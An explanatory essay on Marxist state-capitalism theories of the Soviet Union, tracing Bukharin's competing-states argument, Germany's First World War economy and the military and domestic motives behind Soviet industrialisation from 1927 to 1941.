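# State-capitalism theories of the Soviet Union and whether seizing control escapes competition between states

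## What competitive compulsion is, and what it means to seize control

State-capitalism theories of the Soviet Union are Marxist arguments that the Soviet economy stayed capitalist after the state took industry out of private hands. In these theories, competition forces owners to expand their businesses, and the central question is whether replacing them all with a single public owner removes that pressure. Nikolai Bukharin, a Bolshevik economist, argued during the First World War that states that had taken over their national industries would go on competing with one another. Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist, argued in 1948 that military rivalry put the Soviet Union under the same pressure that market rivalry puts on a firm. The same question comes up whenever a government takes over an economy, or a single technology such as nuclear weapons or artificial intelligence, while a rival government pursues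 the same thing.

### Why owners accumulate

Accumulation means turning part of current output into more means of production (machines, buildings, materials) instead of consuming it. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx treats it as a division of the surplus, which is what the owner has left after paying wages and replacing what production used up. The owner consumes one portion and reinvests the rest. If he reinvests 80 per cent, a surplus of £3,000 adds £2,400 to his capital and a surplus of £1,500 adds £1,200. Marx grants that the owner alone decides the split.

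He then argues that the owner has little choice in this. As techniques develop, a line of business needs more and more capital. An owner who consumes his surplus while his rivals reinvest theirs will soon face competitors with better equipment and lower costs. He loses sales to them, and eventually the capital he only wanted to keep. Competition therefore makes each owner feel the requirements of capitalist production as "external coercive laws", and he has to extend his capital in order to preserve it. In general terms, competitive compulsion is pressure on an actor to do as its rivals do or lose its position, whatever it would prefer.

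Marx compares the capitalist with the miser. Both pile up wealth, but the miser does it from a personal quirk and the capitalist because of the social mechanism he is part of. So a kinder owner would behave much like a greedy one. The same reasoning would apply to a well-meaning official if he faced the same pressure.

Marx's best evidence is in a footnote on working hours. In 1863, 26 firms that owned potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit the hours of children and others. They deplored the existing evils but said that no agreement between manufacturers could prevent them. Cotton manufacturers in Blackburn did agree to run short hours when raw cotton was expensive, for a fixed period that ended in November 1871. The wealthier firms, which combined spinning with weaving, used the general fall in output to expand at the expense of the small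 ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

In both cases the owners wanted a rule that would bind every competitor, and they had a Parliament that could make one. The rule also had to be enforced. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money for officials to carry them out, and Marx reports that they remained a dead letter. Manufacturers who obeyed the Act of 1833 complained to Parliament about competitors who broke it. Sovereign states have no Parliament above them, so the theory is more worrying when the competitors are countries.

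### The workshop and the society around it

Competition among independent producers also determines what a market society produces, without anyone deciding it. Marx called this process the law of value. In *The Nature of Stalinist Russia*, Cliff writes that the law determines the ratios at which goods exchange, how much of each good producers make relative to the others and, through these, how society's total labour time divides among enterprises. For example, if buyers want more shoes than factories supply, the price of shoes rises and profits in the trade rise with it. Capital and workers then move in, and society spends more of its labour on shoes.

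A factory owner decides in advance how many workers to assign to each task, and his authority is undisputed. Marx writes that producers in different factories "acknowledge no other authority but that of competition", and the right proportions emerge only afterwards, as price changes correct earlier mistakes. He argues that in a capitalist society the disorder outside the workshop and the despotism inside it depend on each other. He also noted that the great objection to planning the whole economy, among people who praised factory discipline, was that it would turn society into "one immense factory".

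A government that nationalises everything attempts something of this kind. Planners then decide how many people make shoes, which the price of shoes used to determine, and no factory has to expand to survive competition from the factory across town. But the whole economy, now run like one immense factory, may still have competitors abroad, and its workers still take orders.

Fast Soviet growth does not by itself prove that such a factory is capitalist. Marx observed that societies of very different kinds produce on a growing scale. In his account, growth counts as accumulation of capital only where the means of production confront workers as capital, which is not the case for peasants who own their land and tools. The Marxist economist Rudolf Hilferding made this objection in 1940 and charged his opponents with confusing value and use value, according to Howard and King's survey of the whole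 debate, *'State Capitalism' in the Soviet Union*.

Use value, the other term in that charge, is what a product is good for rather than what it exchanges for. In Cliff's example, a private investor who can make £100,000 by investing a million pounds in either shoes or cannon has no reason to care which. A government with an armed neighbour, however, cares a great deal which of the two its factories make.

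### The Soviet dates

The Soviet Union was the first country to attempt such an economy, and it went through several arrangements in 74 years.

| Years | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1917 | The Bolsheviks, led by Vladimir Lenin, take power in Russia in the October Revolution. |
| 1918–1921 | Civil war. The government nationalises industry and requisitions grain by force. |
| 1921–1928 | New Economic Policy. Peasants pay a fixed tax in kind and may trade what is left; the state keeps large industry. Lenin dies in 1924. |
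| 1928–1932 | First five-year plan. Joseph Stalin abandons the New Economic Policy, forces peasants into collective farms and industrialises at speed. |
| 1941–1945 | War with Nazi Germany. |
| 1945–1991 | Cold War with the United States, with an easing of tension in the 1970s. |
| 1991 | The Soviet Union breaks up. |

In 1921, after the civil war, the Soviet state replaced requisitioning with a tax as a concession to hostile peasants. Lenin (1921), in *Lenin Explains the Tax in Kind and the New Policy*, called this "primarily and mainly a political question", because it concerned relations between the working class and the peasantry. Howard and King treat Stalin's turn, which they date from 1929, as the start of serious argument about state capitalism. Until then critics could describe the Soviet state as a partner or prisoner of private capital, but afterwards hardly any private capital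 remained.

### Ownership, decision rights and two kinds of pressure

Seizing control of an industry can mean acquiring legal title to it or the right to decide what it makes, how much it invests and how its people work, and a state can have either without the other.

Under Soviet concessions during the New Economic Policy, the state held title while a private firm ran production. In an April 1921 speech in *Recorded Speeches*, Lenin described a concession as a contract under which a capitalist organised work such as timber felling or coal mining, paid the government a share of the product and kept the rest as profit. He said the capitalist held a lease for a set period and the state remained the owner. Cliff describes the reverse arrangement in Nazi Germany, where the state bought half the national product, allocated raw materials, steered investment and fixed prices, while firms such as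 Krupp stayed in private hands.

A state can also own industry without being able to run it. In the spring of 1918, a group of Left Communists, including Bukharin, demanded a more determined policy of socialisation. In *“Left-Wing” Childishness*, Lenin (1918) answered that the government had already confiscated more than it had had time to count. He wrote that determination was enough to confiscate a factory, but running it for society required the ability to calculate and distribute, which the new state did not yet have.

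Whoever controls the decisions can face pressure from outside, from rivals who will overtake or defeat a country that falls behind. Pressure can also arise inside production, from the power of managers over workers who have no say in what happens to the surplus. Howard and King make roughly this distinction when they call theories of state capitalism "externalist" or "internalist".

The two kinds of theory lead to different predictions. If the compulsion comes from rival states, investment and arms spending should ease when the rivalry eases, whoever owns the factories, and a country with no rivals would be free of it. If it comes from command over workers, a truce abroad would change little in the factories, and giving workers control would change a good deal. Real cases may mix the two, since managers who want more output have a strong reason to cite a foreign threat.

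### What "state capitalism" has meant

Writers have used "state capitalism" for such different arrangements that they have often been arguing about different things. Howard and King report that before 1917 it generally meant the takeover of industries by a state that private capitalists controlled. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, argued in 1878 that a state becomes more of a capitalist when it takes over production, because the workers remain wage-workers. Bukharin used the phrase for a national economy that had merged with its state.

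Lenin used "state capitalism" to mean something milder, which he favoured. In the 1918 article he listed five kinds of economy coexisting in Russia: peasant farming largely for the household's own use, small production for sale, private capitalism, state capitalism and socialism. State capitalism consisted of the state grain monopoly, entrepreneurs and traders under state control, and co-operatives. Lenin thought that more of this state-supervised private capital would be a step forward, because the real danger came from small traders who evaded every control. He argued that workers who produce values of 1,000 and lose 200 to profiteering and embezzlement should willingly pay 300 for good order, since a workers' state could later cut the charge to 100 or 50. His model was Germany's planned wartime industry, but under a workers' state.

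Howard and King find Lenin's use of "state capitalism" ambiguous. He may have meant a mixed economy with a role for capitalists, or only the use of capitalist management methods in state firms. The concessions of 1921 fit the first reading, and that year Lenin defended the New Economic Policy by repeating the main passage of 1918 nearly word for word.

His critics used the phrase as an accusation. Karl Kautsky, the German social democrat, wrote in 1919 that the state bureaucracy and the capitalist bureaucracy had merged into one. Otto Rühle, a council communist (council communists wanted workers' councils to govern without a ruling party), said in 1924 that nationalisation could produce a tightly centralised economy that was "still capitalism". Raya Dunayevskaya, a former secretary of Leon Trotsky, set out the internalist version most fully in 1941. She argued that the Soviet government had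 the same relation to the whole economy as a capitalist has to a single enterprise, and that the workers had no more control over the means of production than before.

In the same year, Friedrich Pollock of the Frankfurt School used the term for a model that he saw emerging in the West as well, in which a general plan replaces the market and economic laws cease to operate. Pollock allowed for shortages of raw materials and political trouble, but his planners face no economic compulsion, while Cliff's face it constantly from abroad. The two men therefore use the same term but give opposite answers to whether control brings freedom from competition.

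Howard and King themselves conclude that the Soviet Union was not a form of capitalism. Wage labour was widespread there, but they point out that exploitation and inequality also existed in societies before capitalism, and they think that calling the Soviet Union capitalist explains neither Stalin's purges nor the later reforms. They do accept that military competition with the West was crucial to the rise of the Soviet bloc and to its disintegration. One can therefore reject the label and still accept that competition puts pressure on states, which is what matters to a government thinking of taking over an industry.

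### Five questions for any case

Whether seizing control relieves competitive compulsion is partly a matter of fact, and we can compare cases from different countries and decades by asking the same questions about each.

1. Who took control, and of what? The answer should separate title from decision rights.
2. Who was the rival, and was it ahead or behind?
3. How did the rivalry reach decisions? It may have worked through trade, war plans or intelligence reports, or through officials who cited the rival to win a larger budget. A threat that nobody can connect to an actual decision explains little.
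4. What did leaders sacrifice to it? Consumption is the usual answer, but wages, safety or other investment may have paid the bill.
5. Could the leaders have refused, and at what cost?

The last question is the hardest, because people under pressure tend to overstate that pressure. In 1833, English silk manufacturers protested that their factories would stop if they could no longer employ children of any age for ten hours a day. They won an exemption, but Marx reports that a later investigation found they had deliberately lied.

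Cotton is a better test because the owners lost the fight over working hours. After the Ten Hours' Act came into force in 1848, mill owners moved workers in and out of the mill through a fifteen-hour day so that inspectors could not track anyone's hours. One defence was that only this system could preserve Britain's industrial supremacy. Parliament ended the practice in 1850. In 1855 a factory inspector found that Prussian operatives worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones, yet Marx describes 1860 as a year of unparalleled prosperity for the English cotton trade. The owners had been able to afford the shorter day. However, Britain was well ahead of its competitors in machinery, and a country that is behind may be less able to resist competitive pressure.

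## Germany's war economy and Bukharin's theory of competing states, 1914 to 1925

### Control without ownership

Germany's leaders expected the First World War to be short and entered it with almost no plan for running the economy. The historian Hans-Peter Ullmann writes in 1914-1918-online's *Organization of War Economies (Germany)* (2014) that they did little beyond stockpiling weapons and making agreements with private arms manufacturers. Within days of Britain's declaration of war, the industrialist Walther Rathenau warned the War Ministry that essential materials would probably last only a few months if imports stopped. On 9 August 1914 the war minister told Rathenau to set up an organisation to deal with the problem.

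This became the War Raw Materials Department. Rathenau (1915) described its first months to a German audience in *The organization of raw materials supply*. Officials told him that figures on the country's stocks would take six months to assemble, so he questioned the ministry's 900 to 1,000 suppliers instead and learned within three weeks that stocks of most materials would not last a year. The department began with fewer than a dozen scarce materials and eventually managed more than a hundred.

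Its main tool was a new kind of requisition, which left the goods in private hands. The owner of a ton of copper could still sell it, ship it or process it, but only for war purposes. Rathenau did not have the state confiscate all the metal in the country because his staff would then have had to decide whether to roll, draw or cast each of millions of separate lots.

The department set up war corporations, which were private companies under state supervision, to distribute the materials. There were about 200 by the end of the war. Rathenau saw them as a compromise between state socialism and self-management by industry. Ullmann judges them fairly efficient, but adds that they favoured large companies and easily evaded state control.

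The government also set maximum prices for some goods, and until 1916 it intervened mainly in raw materials and food, where the shortages were worst. As the historian Stephen Gross explains in an article for 1914-1918-online, laws of 4 August 1914 had already ended the public's right to exchange banknotes for gold and allowed the Reichsbank, the central bank, to buy short-term government debt. The government then sold nine long-term war loans to the public, one each spring and autumn, and the Reichsbank printed money to cover much of the spending that the loans did not. Currency in circulation rose by 599 per cent during the war. Price controls held down the official cost of living but contributed to shortages and black markets.

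In 1916 a new high command launched the Hindenburg Programme. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, it aimed to triple the output of artillery and machine guns and double that of munitions by May 1917. A new War Office was supposed to direct the effort. The Auxiliary Service Law of 5 December 1916 required men up to 60 who were not in the armed forces to do war work, and it restricted their freedom to change jobs. To get the law passed, the state had to make significant concessions to the unions after a bitter struggle in parliament, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Auxiliary Service Law (December 1916)*.

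Arms manufacturers benefited from the change. They had complained that the War Ministry reduced their profits by insisting too much on quality, and the high command now expanded production regardless of cost. The military emergency was real, but firms also used it to get better terms.

German public spending rose from just under 17 per cent of national product in 1914 to over 70 per cent in 1917. Non-military industrial output fell by almost half between 1913 and 1918. Production stayed in private ownership throughout, but the state took over many of the owners' decisions.

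### From competing firms to competing states

Bukharin wrote *Imperialism and World Economy* in 1915, before the Hindenburg Programme began. He argued that the war was merging each national economy into a single competitor. Censorship and police raids delayed the book's publication, and in a preface dated November 1917 Bukharin said he had rewritten some missing pages and added a last chapter.

The argument starts from competition between individual firms. Firms grow by reinvesting their profits and absorbing smaller rivals. Joint-stock companies then pool the capital of many owners, and large firms combine into trusts, which put a group of enterprises under common management. Fewer competitors remain, but each can put far more goods on the market, so competition between them intensifies.

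Eventually competition ends within a whole branch of industry. Manufacturers still fight suppliers of raw materials over the division of profits, until industrial combines and banks unite these branches too. Bukharin called the result a state-capitalist trust, meaning a national economy that has fused with its state and competes as one unit on the world market. He did not think any country had fully reached this stage, since even the most advanced national economy was less centralised than an ordinary trust.

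In Bukharin's theory, competition shrinks within each country but resumes between countries on a far larger scale. Strong countries then absorb weak ones, much as strong firms absorb weak firms. He compared Germany's seizure of Belgium to a firm absorbing another in the same line of business, and Britain's seizure of Egypt to a manufacturer acquiring a supplier.

Competitors use different methods as they grow. Small firms compete mainly by cutting prices. A trust protected by a tariff can charge high prices at home and use the proceeds to sell below cost abroad. It can also cut off a rival's raw materials or credit. Bukharin noted that some American trusts hired criminal gangs to blow up oil pipes.

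Bukharin argued that when states compete, trade treaties, foreign loans and colonies ultimately depend on the relative strength of armed forces. Any increase in one state's military power "stimulates all the others", just as one country's tariff increase leads to increases elsewhere. Competition thus compels states to arm as it compels firms to cut prices. He rejected the popular idea that arms manufacturers caused wars, arguing that armaments result from economic conflict, as low prices result from competition rather than cause it.

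His own figures only partly support his argument. Military spending per head rose in all eight countries he listed between the 1870s or early 1880s and 1907–08, and it nearly doubled in Germany. He also claimed that arms took an ever larger share of state budgets. That share rose from 38 to 48 per cent in Britain, but it stayed at about 28 per cent in Germany and fell from 27 to 23 per cent in Austria-Hungary. He warned that the German and Austrian figures left out extraordinary spending, so the share may have risen there too.

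The theory is also narrower than it needs to be, because Bukharin treated an army as a weapon in an economic struggle. A government may arm simply because it fears that a neighbour will invade, and the pressure to match a rival's arms would exist in either case.

### Why owners would accept state control

Bukharin thought that competition between states would produce more state control. The struggle on the world market, he wrote, required "a maximum of centralisation and a maximum of state power". Governments also needed money. Germany would have to more than double its revenue to pay for the war, and state monopolies were one way to raise it. Germany already had monopolies on bread, potatoes and nitrates in 1915, and Bukharin quoted a banking journal which reported that disagreements about further monopolies had disappeared overnight.

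Bukharin did not expect large owners to resist a state monopoly. In his view, the people who ran the banks and industrial syndicates also ran the state, so they would still control production and would collect their income from a state bank instead of a syndicate's office. He thought they would also gain from the change, because only a country that had organised its whole economy for war could hope to win.

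Some German professors called this arrangement "State Socialism". Bukharin replied that it was state capitalism, because the same class still controlled the means of production and the country still traded on the world market. He thought workers would be worse off under it, because they would lose the right to strike and to choose their employer, and would become bondsmen attached to the plant.

Events in Germany partly confirmed this. A year after Bukharin wrote, the Auxiliary Service Law restricted workers' choice of employer. But he had also said that gains for workers would become almost impossible, and the same law strengthened the unions and set up joint committees with employee representatives. He had claimed that owners lost nothing under state control, yet colleagues at the electrical company AEG told Rathenau that his requisitions could put 60,000 of their workers out of a job,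 and the War Office later closed small companies. Bukharin had foreseen the ruin of small owners, however, and his claim applied to big business, which could convert to war orders.

### What happened when the war ended

Bukharin expected food rationing and export bans to disappear with peace, but he had "no doubt" that the state's hold on production would keep growing. In Germany, that hold weakened after the war. Some people wanted to keep the war corporations as the basis of an economy run for the national community. But industrialists and union leaders did not trust the authorities to manage the transition, and they pressed for a new Demobilisation Office. Ullmann says this office quickly reduced or abolished the wartime regulations.

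This counts against the view that the war economy was the next lasting stage of capitalism, but not against the view that military rivalry produces state control. Germany improvised most of its controls after the fighting began and dropped them after the fighting had stopped and arms production had halted almost overnight. Economic competition between countries continued after 1918, and protectionism grew stronger, but that was not enough to keep the controls in place. Bukharin had treated commercial and military rivalry as a single pressure towards centralisation, but in Germany most of that pressure came from war.

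The industrialists' hurry also counts against the claim that owners had nothing to lose. State control had suited them while they trusted the people who ran the state, but by the end of 1918 a revolution had put socialists in government. Industrial leaders were content with Joseph Koeth as head of the Demobilisation Office because they expected him not to use the office to restructure the economy along socialist lines.

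Although Germany faced its enemies as one country, its economy never behaved as one firm, because competition inside it never disappeared. The army and civilian industry competed for skilled workers. Under the Hindenburg Programme, according to EBSCO's *Hindenburg Program Militarizes the German Economy*, industrialists with plenty of newly printed money also competed for these workers, while coal and transport ran short. Ullmann concludes that even the War Office failed to manage the arms industry centrally.

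### Whether the rivals could merge

If competition between national economies drives the arms race, a merger of all of them would end it. Karl Kautsky argued during the war that capitalism might be heading that way. Capitalists had growing investments in one another's countries, and with pressure from workers they might give up conquest and exploit the world jointly, a possible phase he called "ultra-imperialism". He compared it to the shorter working day, which workers had won without abolishing capitalism.

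Bukharin accepted that a single world trust was conceivable. He quoted Hilferding, who had written before the war that cartels (agreements among producers to restrict competition) could grow without absolute limit and that one general cartel could in theory regulate all production. But Bukharin argued that rivals make stable agreements only when they are roughly equal. A country with lower production costs expects to win on the market, and a country with a stronger army expects to win by force, so neither has a reason to settle. Countries that are equal today must also expect to stay equal, because one that expects to pull ahead will prefer to wait.

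A stronger country could demand the larger share in a settlement and avoid the cost of fighting. Bukharin answered that the people who decide do not bear most of that cost, since taxes for war fall mainly on workers. He also doubted that promises would hold, because no state could be sure that a rival would not secretly continue the policy it had agreed to abandon, and cartels often broke up when market conditions changed. A partial merger would only make the competitors larger, and a united Europe would arm against America and Asia.

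These obstacles to an agreement are serious whether or not one accepts Marxism. Bukharin's reply to Kautsky's point about workers is weaker. He said that pressure from below would either be too weak to change anything or strong enough to bring socialism, but the shorter working day was a real change that fell short of socialism. However, Parliament had imposed it on every employer, and Kautsky's states would have had to create an equivalent authority themselves.

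A world trust could also come about if one power conquered all the others. Bukharin thought the wars this required would provoke revolution first. Lenin agreed in his *Introduction* to the book, written in December 1915. He had "no doubt" that development was heading towards a single world trust that would swallow every enterprise and every state. But he expected the process to involve so many conflicts that capitalism would "turn into its opposite" before the trust was complete.

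Kautsky's claim was more modest than these attacks suggest. In the passage Lenin quoted, Kautsky said only that ultra-imperialism was thinkable and that there was not yet enough evidence to say whether it could be realised. Lenin, by contrast, made a firm prediction. Revolution came to Russia in 1917, but the leading capitalist powers survived it and remained rivals.

In a footnote to his chapter on the war economy, Bukharin wrote that a completed world trust would no longer be capitalism, because production for the market would have ended. It would not be socialism either, because one class would still rule another, with more power than before. He thought it would most resemble a slave economy without a slave market. So he believed that ending competition between states would remove the outside pressure but leave the workers no freer.

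### Hilferding's organised capitalism

According to Howard and King, Hilferding had interpreted the German war economy much as Bukharin had, but he preferred the term "organised capitalism". After the war he made it the subject of a programmatic article in the first issue of his journal *Die Gesellschaft*. He argued that monopolies were replacing free competition, bringing more conscious management of industry and a tendency to overcome the anarchy of the market within capitalism. He also asked whether states could limit their sovereignty in favour of an organisation above them, and so secure peace without abolishing capitalism. Britain and the United States, which had won the war, now had more interest in consolidating their gains than in expanding further.

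In *Contradictions of Imperialist Capitalism* (1925), Bukharin, by then a leading figure in the Soviet government, agreed with Hilferding that industry was becoming more organised inside each country. But he argued that overcoming anarchy at home intensified it abroad, where a few giant competitors replaced many small ones and did more damage when they fought. He said Hilferding was looking at national industry and ignoring the world economy.

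He then applied his 1915 argument to the new situation. States could form a world trust by agreement or through the victory of the strongest. Agreement required equal power, and nobody could claim the powers were equal in 1925. America had won, but "infinite space" lay between its victory and a world organised by America. He pointed to conflicts within Europe, rivalry between America and Japan, colonial revolts and opposition from workers.

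Bukharin caricatured Hilferding in places. In the words Bukharin quoted, Hilferding described a tendency towards order and asked a question about peace, but Bukharin attacked him for announcing that anarchy had been overcome and crises were disappearing. Bukharin's central objection is still sound, because better management inside a country does nothing by itself to restrain its rivals. But he did more to assert than to prove that domestic organisation makes rivalry abroad worse. Germany already had powerful cartels before 1914, but most state direction of its economy came after the war had begun.

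### Whether Bukharin meant the Soviet Union

Bukharin built the theory of state-capitalist trusts to explain capitalist powers such as Germany, Britain and the United States. In his 1915 text he specifically excluded Russia, then still under the tsar, because he considered it too backward to qualify. In his preface of November 1917 he described the Bolshevik seizure of power as socialism's greatest victory. In the 1925 article he contrasted capitalism with a communist society organised on a definite plan, and he did not count the Soviet Union among the competing trusts.

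In 1918 Bukharin belonged to the Left Communists, whose paper *Kommunist* used the phrase "state capitalism" against the Soviet government. Howard and King find the group's meaning unclear, but its stated complaint was about "immense trusts directed by industrial captains" that only looked like state enterprises from outside. The group objected to the power of businessmen over industry and did not argue that a fully nationalised economy would remain capitalist because it had foreign rivals.

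Bukharin's definition of capitalism was also an obstacle to that argument, because it required trade on the world market and, more importantly in his view, a capitalist class that monopolised the means of production. Anyone extending his theory to the Soviet Union would have to show that its officials had become such a class, or that outside competition was enough to make an economy capitalist without one.

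## Why the Soviet Union industrialised at speed, 1927 to 1941

If competition between states forces them to accumulate, the pressure should be easiest to see in a country that owned almost all its industry and was weaker than its rivals, such as the Soviet Union in the 1930s. The economic historian Mark Harrison (2016), in *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941*, estimates that household consumption fell from four-fifths of national spending in 1913 to barely more than half in 1940, while the share going to investment and government, including the army, rose to match. Most of this shift came between 1928 and 1937, and it was faster than any a market economy has made in peacetime.

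Cliff attributed this to military competition, but Soviet leaders also had several domestic reasons to hold down consumption. They gave some of them in the same speeches in which they warned of war.

### The debate about pace

In the 1920s, Bolshevik economists agreed that the country should industrialise but disagreed about how fast and who should pay for it. Most people still lived on small peasant farms, and industry needed the farms' grain to feed its workers and pay for imported machinery.

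Yevgeny Preobrazhensky, a member of the Left Opposition around Leon Trotsky, argued that state industry was too small to finance its own expansion. He thought the state would therefore have to take resources from the peasants, for instance by charging them high prices for factory goods and paying them little for grain. He called this primitive socialist accumulation, after Marx's term for the dispossession that gave capitalism its start. He also argued that industries making machines and materials had to grow faster than the rest of the economy.

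Bukharin, who had once described states driven to centralise by their rivals, now favoured gradual growth. He expected peasants to sell less grain if the state squeezed them. He thought industry should expand along with the countryside and make goods that peasants wanted to buy. The planners were similarly divided. One group, which Bukharin supported, started from existing trends in the peasant economy. The other started from the industry it wanted and worked out what that would require. Gleb Krzhizhanovsky (1928), the head of the state planning agency, favoured the second approach in *Directions for Drawing Up the Five Years’ Plan of National Economy*.

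Both sides wanted growth so that people could eventually consume more. In *The Preobrazhenskii-Feldman Myth and the Soviet Industrialization*, the economist Vladimir Kontorovich (2013) points out that Preobrazhensky mentioned defence but did not make it central to his argument. He adds that Preobrazhensky later criticised the first five-year plan for investing too much. Preobrazhensky's theory gives a domestic reason to invest heavily for a time, but no reason to hold consumption down permanently.

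Party politics decided the debate. In December 1927 Stalin and Bukharin defeated the Left at the Fifteenth Party Congress. Stalin then took over much of the Left's programme and turned against Bukharin. The Central Committee denounced Bukharin's *Observations of an Economist* (1928) that November, and he lost all his leading positions in 1929. The sequence suggests that Stalin picked his economic policy partly to defeat rivals. That would help explain when he changed course, but not why he kept investment high for years after he had beaten them.

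### Rumours of war and a shortage of grain

In 1927 Britain broke off diplomatic relations with Moscow, an assassin killed the Soviet diplomat Voeikov, and talk of war spread through the Soviet Union. Harrison thinks the war scares of the 1920s were mostly just scares, but that Bolshevik leaders would have expected a war without them because they took the existence of a foreign enemy on faith.

In his account, the scares mattered because they revealed discontent at home. The security police reported that it rose sharply whenever rumours of war spread, and the leaders remembered that hunger and military defeats had led to revolution in 1917. The scares were also useful to politicians, who accused their critics of treason, and to generals, who drew up war plans that called for more industry. The foreign threat therefore influenced economic policy largely through the government's fear of its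 own population.

The grain crisis was more immediate. Peasants had little reason to sell their grain, because the state paid low prices for it and used so much industrial capacity for investment that too little remained to make the goods peasants wanted. In 1927 the authorities began arresting private traders, and in 1928 Stalin and other leaders travelled to the Urals and Siberia to requisition grain by force.

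Historians can treat the grain shortage as a domestic cause of the turn to a command economy, but the government had helped to create it. Harrison says the government's peacetime priority was to secure the regime by building military and industrial power. It could have paid more for grain or invested less, but it used force instead.

Lenin had earlier blamed war for a similar choice, saying that war and ruin had forced the first command economy on the Bolsheviks during the civil war. Harrison rejects this because the main elements of that economy were in place by the early summer of 1918, after the peace with Germany and before serious fighting began in the civil war.

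### Stalin's case for speed

In *Industrialisation of the country and the Right Deviation in the C.P.S.U.(B.)*, Stalin (1928) told the Central Committee that a slower pace was possible in the abstract, but that external and internal conditions ruled it out. He argued that technology in the capitalist countries was advancing "by leaps and bounds" and that the Soviet Union could not stay independent without an industrial base for defence.

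He then said the question of speed would be less acute if Soviet industry were already as developed as Germany's, or if workers' governments also ruled in advanced countries such as Germany and France, which could supply machines in return for raw materials and food. The theory of competitive compulsion makes much the same prediction.

Stalin's internal reason would have applied even without a foreign rival. Socialist industry, he said, was an island in a sea of small farms. Following Lenin, he believed that small-scale farming gave capitalism a surer economic basis in Russia than communism had. Unless industry supplied the machinery to reorganise agriculture, a return to capitalism might become inevitable. The speech also attacked Bukharin's wing of the party, which Stalin called the chief danger at that moment.

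In *The Tasks of Business Executives*, a speech to a conference of industrial managers on 4 February 1931, Stalin refused to slow the pace of industrialisation. The managers had promised to raise output by 45 per cent that year, after a 25 per cent increase in 1930 that missed the target of 31 to 32 per cent. Stalin said that the Mongols, Turks, Swedes, Poles, British, French and Japanese had all beaten Russia because it was backward. "We are fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries," he said, and the country had to make up the distance in ten years or go under.

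When Stalin gave the speech in February 1931, Hitler was not yet in power and Japan had not yet seized Manchuria. The speech came to look prophetic because Germany invaded ten years and four months later. Stalin also told the managers that production was falling sharply in every capitalist country. By his own account the gap was already closing, but he demanded that they go faster.

The speech also shows how a foreign threat could put pressure on factory managers. Soviet managers had no competitors at home, their buyers would take whatever they made, and the state covered their losses. Harrison writes that the pressure on them came from the party. Stalin told them that the resources for the plan existed and that they lacked only the ability to use them, so a manager who fell short was letting the country down in front of its enemies.

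It was dangerous to argue for a lower target. The first five-year plan, which a party conference approved in April 1929, promised to treble the output of investment goods and raise consumption per head by two-thirds. The country could not do both, but people who doubted the targets risked arrest. In 1931 Stalin called on the party to thrash the "so-called wise men" who talked about realistic plans. Some of the excess in the investment drive probably came from this danger in arguing for less, and not from anything a foreign government did.

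### Factories first, weapons later

The army got little money at first, which is odd if military rivalry drove industrialisation. The published budgets don't show how much it got, because the government falsified them. Harrison and Davies (1997), in *The Soviet military-economic effort during the second five-year plan (1933-1937)*, found in the archives that the military commissariat spent 4,299 million roubles in 1933, compared with the published figure of 1,421 million. The table combines their figures with Harrison's own and with those in Stalin's speeches.

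| Year | Industry and investment | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–29 | Planned industrial investment of 1,650 million roubles, a quarter more than the year before | 880 million roubles, about a tenth of the state budget |
| 1930 | Industrial output up 25 per cent | Defence share of the budget falls |
| 1931 | Target of 45 per cent growth in industrial output | 7 per cent of the budget, the lowest share between the wars |
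| 1932 | Large cuts in investment plans from August | 4,034 million roubles, about a tenth of the budget; four times as many weapons bought as in 1930 |
| 1933 | Total investment falls slightly | 4,299 million roubles; investment in arms factories falls 22 per cent |
| 1934 | Industrial output up 20 per cent | 5,355 million roubles |
| 1935 | Industrial output up 23 per cent | 11 per cent of the budget; fewer weapons bought as factories change to new models |
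| 1936 | Third good year in a row for output and living standards | Budget of 14,800 million roubles, 16 per cent of the total |
| 1937 | End of four years that brought most of the growth since 1913 | Up to 1.7 million people in the armed forces |
| 1938–1940 | National output stagnates | Almost a third of the budget by 1940; 4.2 million people in the armed forces |

The percentages are shares of the state budget, which was taking up a growing share of the economy, so defence spending could rise sharply even if its percentage stayed the same. Harrison and Davies estimate that, after adjusting for inflation, defence spending in 1932 and 1933 was over three times its 1928–29 level.

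The defence burden, military spending as a share of national output, started very low. The economist Abram Bergson estimated that real defence spending grew tenfold between 1928 and 1937 and another 2.7 times by 1940. National output only doubled over the same twelve years. These figures imply that the burden rose more than tenfold. Harrison and Davies find that archival evidence does not support Bergson's series particularly well, but their own count of weapons also grew far faster than the economy, by at least twenty times between 1930 and 1940.

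The usual explanation for the late start is that a country has to build steelworks and machine-tool plants before it can mass-produce tanks. The number of arms plants fits this. The secret core of the defence industry had 45 establishments at the end of the 1920s, 183 in December 1936 and 218 in 1939, so the government had built most of them before the steepest rise in military spending. After 1936 orders grew too quickly for the specialised plants, and civilian factories took on much of the work.

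In an earlier paper, *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime* (2008), Harrison argues that Stalin's economy was designed to correct two weaknesses that had ruined Russia in the First World War. The country had too little industrial capacity, and its peasants had stopped selling food to the towns. A government preparing for a war ten years away would build capacity first and buy most of its weapons later, since weapons bought in 1929 would be obsolete by the time it needed them.

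The trouble with this explanation is that almost any factory is useful in a war, so almost any investment can count as preparation. The cuts the leaders made when they ran short are better evidence. In July 1932 they planned to order 3,030 million roubles' worth of military equipment for 1933, but in December the Politburo, the party's top committee, limited those orders to 1,800 million. They also cut investment in arms factories by more than they cut investment as a whole. They made these cuts while the threat in the east was growing, as Japan had taken Manchuria the year before.

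The cuts followed enormous increases in 1931 and early 1932. They suggest that in 1932 the leaders believed they still had time, but they do not show that the leaders had stopped worrying about war. The rearmament that began in 1936 is easier to attribute to foreign rivals, because by then Hitler was in power and openly planned to expand eastward.

### The evidence for a military motive

Kontorovich makes the most direct case that industrialisation had a military purpose from the start. He quotes the instructions that the party congress adopted in December 1927 for the first five-year plan. The first instruction was to consider a possible attack and give maximum attention to the industries that mattered most for defence and economic stability in wartime. Investment, consumption and agriculture came later in the document.

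Many Western economists had traced the priority for heavy industry to Preobrazhensky and the planner Grigory Feldman. In Feldman's mathematical model, an economy grows faster if it puts more of its new investment into making machines. But Feldman published in November 1928, eleven months after the congress had chosen the policy. Kontorovich thinks Stalin did not need a theorist to know that guns require steel, since rulers such as Peter the Great had acted on the same idea. Kontorovich developed his case further in *The Military Origins of Soviet Industrialization* (2015).

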